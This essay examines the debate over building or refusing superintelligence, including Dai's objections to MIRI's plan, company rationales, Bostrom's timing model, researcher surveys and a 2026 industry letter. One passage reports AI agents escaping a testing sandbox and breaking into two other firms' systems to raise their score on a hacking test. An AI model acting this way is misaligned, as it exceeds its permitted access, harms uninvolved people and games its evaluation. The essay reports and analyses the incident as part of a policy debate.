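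The signatories had different reasons for signing the same sentence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes some of them. Bengio spoke of how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests he would like to get there. Russell said the statement was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far". Bengio and Russell would presumably change their minds if someone solved the safety problem. Moore and Fry might not, and they come closest of the signatories quoted to holding a taboo.

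The Future of Life Institute published a poll at about the same time. The poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to the institute's press release, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, 73 per cent supported robust regulation, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

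These figures show that the first condition is popular in the United States. They are weaker evidence for the claim by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5 per cent from 100, but the remaining 95 per cent would include anyone who was unsure or who wanted a race with more regulation. And if superintelligence would affect everyone, a survey of Americans cannot establish what "the public" wants.

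Together the two conditions go further than the proof of safety Yudkowsky demanded after 2002. Under the Statement, even a perfectly aligned CEV could not be built until people wanted it. But the Statement is brief and leaves a large gap, because it does not specify who would decide when scientists agree or how much public support is enough.

### Dai's five objections

Wei Dai thought that opponents of superintelligence were relying too heavily on the claim that alignment is technically hard. If a company convinced enough people that it had solved alignment, a campaign built on that claim would lose its main argument. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, written in late 2025, he therefore gave five reasons why MIRI's plan of about 2013 would have been a bad one even if alignment had turned out to be easy:

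1. MIRI was "rolling their own metaethics", meaning that it would have built new or disputed ideas about what makes moral claims true into a machine that nobody could later correct.
2. A small team could not have found all the illegible safety problems, which are dangers that developers and decision-makers do not recognise and which therefore do not stop them.
3. If everything else had gone well, a few people would at some point have had the power to change or destroy the world.
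4. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with this if they had known about it, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules.
5. The plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention and money.

The first objection takes its phrase from cryptographers, who advise never to "roll your own" encryption because an amateur's code can look unbreakable to the person who wrote it. One reader asked whether Yudkowsky should have waited for academic philosophers to agree with him, given that their field might be too broken to recognise a right answer. Dai was mainly concerned about acting on the answer. A team that builds a disputed theory of ethics into a sovereign AI may be unable to fix errors that critics find later, whereas a theory that is only published can be debated for decades.

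Nielsen's 2026 talk opens with a good example of an illegible danger, although he did not use Dai's term. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 they expected. Its designers had wrongly believed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would play no part in the explosion. Nobody thought lithium-7 needed checking, and more care with the other form would not have revealed the mistake.

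Dai used the second objection to argue that a small team could never be justified in feeling confident enough to launch. A rational team would see this and never launch, which made the plan pointless, and a team that launched anyway would be reckless. "Pointless" is slightly too strong, because a team that never launches may still discover things that help others. But the argument is a strong objection to a team whose stated aim is to build the machine.

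Dai said he would be more comfortable, though still worried, if thousands of first-rate researchers had examined a design over years or decades, as cryptographers do before they adopt a new standard. MIRI could not have arranged this, because its plan required speed and secrecy.

### Compared with what?

Byrnes replied in the same discussion, partly because he felt somebody should argue the other side. He set the fifth objection aside and accepted that the other four described "really bad things", but thought they came from the whole situation and that no project could escape them. He imagined superintelligence being built instead by an international public laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. He agreed that the laboratory would follow a better procedure, but thought its staff would still have to rely on unproven philosophy and would still miss illegible problems,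 and that some of them would end up able to seize enormous power. If they waited for the world's consent, someone else would build superintelligence first.

He had always understood the case for MIRI's plan to be that it was a very bad plan but every other plan was worse. To refute that, a critic has to describe an alternative and compare the two, not just list the plan's faults. Dai accepted the point and offered his own alternative, which was to raise human intelligence first and try to delay AI until then.

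Byrnes was right about how to compare plans, but his claim that the four problems are unavoidable depends on his belief that nobody can stop superintelligence for long. A laboratory that expects a rival to finish next year has to use whatever philosophy it has. If governments had stopped its rivals, the laboratory could publish its design, wait for critics to respond and hold a vote. That would reduce at least the first, second and fourth problems, but the third would remain because somebody has to operate the machine.

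Byrnes and Dai disagree mainly about whether a long delay is possible. Byrnes thinks that superintelligence needs ideas more than computing power, and that ideas are hard to confiscate. He says Yudkowsky also doubts that a ban can last and hopes at best for an extra decade or two, after which people would need another plan. Dai admitted that his conclusion had hardly changed in twelve years. He still thought people should slow the transition to AI to gain time to think.

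### Who started the race

Dai's fifth objection is partly historical. He cited an article reporting that Shane Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Dai had looked for Yudkowsky's reasons for the introduction but could not find them.

Byrnes answered that Yudkowsky had been both trying to build a Friendly AI and telling people how important superintelligence would be. The talk and the introduction were part of the second effort, and MIRI could have done either without the other. Yudkowsky did not yet regard AI as a danger in 2000, so the talk was not a warning. Byrnes doubted that Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, had started the company to beat MIRI. He guessed that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail, since DeepMind took a completely different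 technical approach.

The evidence about OpenAI supports a similar conclusion. On Twitter in February 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted to shut such companies down. An email that Altman sent to Elon Musk in May 2015, later made public through a lawsuit, is better evidence of OpenAI's motives. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google, which already owned DeepMind, to do it first.

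Yudkowsky's talks and introductions probably helped start the race, but there is little sign that anyone entered it to overtake MIRI. Altman's email suggests a subtler version of Dai's charge, because its reasoning closely resembles MIRI's argument that somebody will build this, so it had better be us. OpenAI's founders could have learned that reasoning from MIRI or worked it out themselves, since Vinge had made much the same point about bans in 1993.

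Nielsen took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then decided to stop working on neural networks and declined further involvement. He has said he is still tempted to work towards superintelligence, because it would be enjoyable and lucrative and might even be the only way to bring about a good future.

The other half of Dai's objection, that MIRI's plan drowned out calls for a pause, has less support. A reader reasonably asked for examples. Few people were calling for a pause before 2015, and they might have struggled to get attention whatever MIRI did.

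### Signing with an exception

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who had signed the Statement, defended part of the old plan in the same discussion. If a team had a real solution to alignment, had checked it three or four times, and had followed "a sane and moral process" for deciding how to govern the result, he would want the team to go ahead, even if that meant burning all the GPUs. He called concentrated power and the world's distrust very serious concerns, but said that in some situations he would pretty plausibly tell the team to act anyway.

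Dai was surprised, because this seemed to contradict the Statement, since a secret team in a hurry could not obtain scientific consensus or public support. He asked whether anyone had written down what the sane and moral process would be. Benson-Tilsen replied that he thought no one should build AGI, but that if someone was going to build it anyway, it might be right to build it first, provided you could align it.

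The two positions are consistent if the Statement describes what governments should enforce and the exception describes what to do when they have failed. The exception is also narrower than it may sound, because Benson-Tilsen thought building a Task AGI would be so difficult that it was a bad plan. Dai said he would have been more inclined to forgive MIRI if it had at least declared, while pursuing its plan, that nobody should build AGI.

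He would not endorse the exception himself, because people tend to see themselves as good and careful and others as evil and reckless. Anyone who uses it has to judge that somebody else is about to build AGI and that their own version is safe. The head of any leading AI company could sincerely make both judgements.

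## The case for building it, and what the builders did (2023 to 2026)

The companies trying to build superintelligence have published their reasons, which are moral as well as commercial. The first is that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so careful people should lead. The second is that people will die during any delay whom the technology could have saved. The third is that people can learn to make powerful AI safe only by working on systems close to the most powerful ones. These arguments are independent. Someone who expects an international ban to hold will reject the first, but may still think that a ban would cause deaths by delaying cures.

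### What the companies say they want

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI said the benefits of AGI are so great that stopping its development forever would be neither possible nor desirable. It planned to release steadily more powerful systems, so that people and institutions would have time to adapt to each one.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, was more pessimistic. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it treated the difficulty of alignment as unknown and planned for three cases. If alignment is easy, the main dangers are misuse and the upheaval that powerful AI would cause. If alignment is hard but possible, research like Anthropic's might determine whether it succeeds. If alignment is practically impossible, Anthropic said it would gather the evidence and try to persuade the world not to build dangerous AI. Its stated commitment to building is therefore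 conditional, although Anthropic itself would judge which case applies.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build a single product, a safe superintelligence. The company planned to advance AI's abilities as fast as possible while always keeping its safety work ahead. Its founders thought having no other products would protect it from commercial pressure.

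Microsoft's aim is the most modest. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, wrote that he wanted very capable systems that work within limits and serve people, for example by diagnosing disease. He did not want an unbounded machine with a high degree of autonomy. His position is close to the narrowest of the four refusals, which accepts powerful AI but rejects a benevolent ruler.

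None of these companies proposes a sovereign that would carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes, which was the plan in 2004. But a company that promises to keep its machine within limits also chooses those limits, and can loosen them if a competitor loosens its own.

The companies' aims all assume that alignment has a reasonable chance of working. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect AI goals to conflict with human ones. Svarc replied in *Defending Alignment* that conflict does not by itself imply destruction. Countries, for example, have long-term goals, keep armies in peacetime and favour their own citizens over foreigners, so we can predict that they will conflict with some people. Showing that they will destroy humanity would also require a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons in the hands of leaders willing to use them.

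Svarc gave a similar answer to the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but that does not mean he should always want more. The pessimists need the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI would do best by pursuing power even if this destroyed humanity, and Svarc thought they had not defended it. He also thought their evidence from present systems was weak, citing as one example a model that learned to ask an unnecessary question before doing a sum.

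This is a good reply to anyone who thinks failure is certain. It is less help to the builders, who need a decent probability of success. Countries also restrain one another, but rivals could not restrain a superintelligence that was far ahead of them.

### If somebody will build it anyway

Vinge made the first argument in 1993, and Altman repeated it to Musk in 2015. Anthropic's current version is in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic describes itself there as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. It also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed more cautiously and under less commercial pressure.

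Invented numbers show when the bet is worth making. Suppose that without another careful company, the arrival of superintelligence has a 0.30 probability of going well. A careful company now enters. It has a 0.4 probability of taking the lead, and if it leads, things go well with probability 0.5. If it does not lead, the old figure of 0.30 still applies. The total is

(0.4 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.30) = 0.38.

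The company has improved the world's chances by eight percentage points. Someone who could have founded it, but refused because they believed nobody should build superintelligence, would have avoided blame for building it while leaving everyone else with worse chances.

But a new company also attracts investors, trains staff who later join its rivals, and gives those rivals another competitor to beat. Suppose the extra haste cuts every chance of success by a quarter. The entrant's 0.5 becomes 0.375, the others' 0.30 becomes 0.225, and the total falls from 0.38 to 0.285, which is below the 0.30 if the company had stayed out. Entering breaks even when the cut is about 21 per cent, because 0.30 is about 79 per cent of 0.38.

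The result depends heavily on how careful the entrant really is. If its chance of success is 0.35 instead of 0.5, the total before any loss from haste is only 0.32, and a cut of about 6 per cent removes the benefit. But the entrant might also shame its rivals into behaving better, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top". If the entrant's chance were 0.5 and it raised its rivals' chance from 0.30 to 0.35, haste would have to cut everyone's chances by about 27 per cent to remove the benefit.

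Nobody knows the real figures, and the people who estimate them are usually the ones who want to start the company. The same argument can also be used to justify new companies indefinitely. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, some of their colleagues left to found Anthropic, and Sutskever left to found Safe Superintelligence. If each new careful company has the same 0.4 probability of taking the lead, and each cuts everyone's chances by 10 per cent, the first raises the probability of a good outcome from 0.30 to about 0.34, and the second to just under 0.35. The third lowers it to 0.33. By the fifth it is 0.29, below where it started, even if every founder was sincere.

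OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a partial remedy. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. If every company kept such a promise, fewer would be competing as AGI got closer. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, and a company that has told its staff they are the careful ones may find it hard to see a competitor as careful too.

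The argument also relies on the premise that refusal changes only who builds the machine. A person who declines to join a laboratory and campaigns for an enforceable ban is trying to make that premise false, and the calculation above gives no reason against trying.

### What delay costs

Twelve years after publishing *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered what might be lost by waiting to build it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reversed the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will follow. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejected the comparison with Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play is safe.

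His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everybody dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

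(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The threshold is this high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 40, the acceptable risk would fall to a third. Averages also hide a conflict between generations. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 8 years left should accept a risk of up to 71 per cent, while someone with 60 years left should refuse anything above 25 per cent. Both would be reasoning correctly, but a single launch would expose both to the same risk.

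The more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, an early launch is favoured when safety progress is very fast, because the danger soon passes, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays make sense at rates in between, but even these mostly last less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. If the risk is extreme and research cannot reduce it, the best option in the model is never to launch. Under many assumptions, Bostrom favours moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

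The model overstates how many people would die in the early years of a delay. It uses the same yearly risk of death for every age, which comes to 2.5 per cent if people have an average of 40 years left. But 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is only about 0.75 per cent of the people alive. Suppose that a year of research would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 19 per cent. The chance of success would rise from 80 to 81 per cent, a relative improvement of 1.25 per cent. That is worth waiting for if 0.75 per cent of people die during the year, but not if 2.5 per cent do. In a long delay, the yearly risk of death would rise as people who are middle-aged now grew old.

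Bostrom also says that a later launch would make sense if medicine could greatly extend life without superintelligence. In that case the best launch date might be 50 years away. He does not estimate how likely such medical progress is, although the answer could reverse his conclusion.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately counts only the interests of people alive today, which is its largest omission. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. Introducing the new paper to forum readers, he warned that it leaves out important factors that anyone would need to consider before choosing a date. In the LessWrong discussion, a reply that appears to be his says that he would not argue that the paper's stance is the correct one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was less guarded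 in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), where he summarised the paper under a heading that concluded "we should go for it".

The paper still seriously weakens the idea that refusing to build superintelligence does no harm. Anyone who wants to ban it for a century has to accept that billions of people may die who could have lived, just as anyone who builds it has to accept that it may kill them sooner. But the comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A heart patient agrees to an operation that no one else has to undergo, while superintelligence could kill people who never agreed to the risk.

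### Learning from systems that exist

The third argument is that companies should build systems they can test. Anthropic made this argument in its *Core Views*, in effect replying to Karnofsky's complaint about relying on a theory that nobody could test. Many of the worst problems may appear only in AI close to human ability, and some safety methods work only with capable models. For example, Anthropic trains Claude partly by having it criticise its own answers against written principles, which is not useful if the model cannot follow the principles.

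An incident in the summer of 2026 supports this argument, but also shows the harm that can come from acting on it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that some of its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment. Once online, they broke into the systems of at least two other firms (Hugging Face and Modal Labs) to get a better score on a test of their hacking skills. Researchers had predicted for years that an AI might break rules to get a better score, but OpenAI learned from the incident exactly which barrier its agents could get through, which a theorist could not have told it.

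But the staff of Hugging Face and Modal Labs had not agreed to take part in the experiment. People could recover from the failure and learn from it because these agents could do only limited harm. Yudkowsky objects that learning from failures stops working once a system can do irreparable harm, and that the last safe test may look very much like the first fatal one. A company that relies on this method therefore needs a way to know when the next failure would be too big to repair.

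The companies also use the argument to justify more than it supports. A researcher needs access to a frontier model to study it, but does not need to own it, sell it or train its successor first. A government could require companies to admit outside researchers, or could run one large public laboratory. Anthropic seems to have felt this tension early. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, then released it in 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

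Safe Superintelligence originally planned to release nothing until it had its finished product, and so to give up one source of such lessons. Sutskever has since moved towards OpenAI's view. He told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine a powerful AI until they see one.

### How common the refusal is

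Surveys of AI researchers show caution about speed but very little refusal to seek a good superintelligence, which suggests that seeking one is not taboo among them.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific societies, surveyed 475 respondents to accompany a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of these, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 53 per cent were in North America. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, quote the survey's main result on AGI: 77 per cent gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent to pursuing AGI directly. The 77 per cent were not necessarily against AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70 per cent opposed pausing research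 until safety mechanisms were in place.

Most respondents therefore rejected the demand to prove safety first, at least as a condition for research. They came much closer to agreeing with the objection that no small group should act for everyone, since 82 per cent thought the public should control AGI if private companies develop it. The figures may describe fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 31 per cent answered the questions about, for example, AI with a physical body.

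For the much larger University College London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues invited almost 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies from June and July 2024. Of those who replied, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. Eighty-seven per cent thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or roughly balance them. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that four in ten said people should not develop AI as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent said they should.

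Researchers in the survey also named the one thing that worried them most. About 3 per cent named existential risk, and 11 per cent named malicious use. Only a handful of the 3,718 written answers, 0.1 per cent, mentioned a lack of public participation. Consent has been an issue in this dispute since Hibbard, and researchers who didn't name it as their chief worry may still care about it. Someone who fears fake news most can also want a vote on superintelligence.

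Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent compared with 1 per cent), but they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This roughly fits the first argument for building, but it may equally reflect enthusiasm for the technology, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of his 111 respondents, 23 per cent wanted it as fast as possible, 28 per cent soon, 42 per cent eventually but not soon, and only 7 per cent, or about eight people, never. The ten or so safety researchers mostly chose "eventually", and none appears to have chosen "never".

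Field's sample was small, and only about one in ten of the people he contacted replied. Of the experts he surveyed, 77 per cent had never heard of coherent extrapolated volition or had heard only the name. Most AI researchers cannot have a taboo against Yudkowsky's plan, because they do not know what it is.

All three surveys are also old for this field. The largest predates AI models that reason at length before answering, and all three predate AI agents breaking into companies. Respondents may also have been unusually interested in such questions.

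There is better evidence of a taboo among effective altruists, a much smaller community, and it concerns the speed of AI development. Matthew Barnett worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, before he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. In 2025 he complained that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value among effective altruists, even though it rests on factual assumptions he found questionable. A well-known campaigner for a pause in AI development had called him a "sellout and traitor".

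The word "traitor" fits one of the tests for a taboo, since it attacks Barnett's character without disputing his case. But other effective altruists called the attack unreasonable, and one pointed out that he had betrayed nobody, because he had argued openly against a slowdown for years. His more careful critics worried about trust, fearing that people who had gained their skills and reputation in an organisation funded by donors concerned about safety were now using them to speed up AI. Barnett denied misusing any money or planning to make meaningful use of his earlier work. Another critic accepted his right to make the argument but objected to his acting on it, comparing the case to philosophy, where people may argue that existence is bad but nobody tolerates murderers.

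The episode is also quite different from a taboo against a Friendly Singularity. Many people who want to slow AI down would like to see an aligned superintelligence one day, and think that rushing makes it less likely.

### The builders ask for brakes

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that it asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down, if this ever becomes necessary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years. The statement opens with the hope that AI could create a dramatically better future. The signatories also warn that the companies believe they may be close to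 automating AI research itself, which is the mechanism Good described and which the signatories themselves work on.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to Willison (2026), it had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Altman had also changed his tone. According to Axios, he called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said in a podcast interview that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

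Axios described the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two companies would both prefer slowing down together to racing. If the other slows down, each can win the market by continuing, and if the other continues, each will lose the market by slowing down. So both continue, however good their intentions. An outside body that can check on both companies and punish cheating might solve this. The letter's request therefore matters more than its mild wording suggests. If governments could do this, "somebody will build it anyway" would no longer be true by default, and the first argument for building would be much weaker.

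Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, however, the letter puts the burden of proof on those who want to slow down. Companies carry on until someone decides that slowing down is necessary, so a developer who is unsure whether a new system is dangerous could continue, whereas the Statement would require it to stop.

One difficulty with waiting for governments is that they move slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The complaint is fair, but Amodei runs one of the companies that set the pace of AI development. If governments cannot keep up, they could try to move faster or slow the companies down, and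 the July letter requests tools for slowing them down.

Later in 2026 Amodei published an essay on the same theme titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI shelved a planned release, and AI companies signed an accord at the White House. These steps affect how quickly companies build superintelligence and who watches them do it, but none commits a company to giving up that aim.

The builders have still accepted some of the arguments for refusing. By pausing in July, OpenAI conceded that some discoveries should stop a training run, a small step towards requiring proof of safety before continuing. By asking the government for ways to slow development, the letter's signatories conceded that their employers should not set the pace alone, as Hibbard had argued in 2003. The signatories did not ask for public consent, however, and OpenAI kept the power to decide when it was safe to resume.
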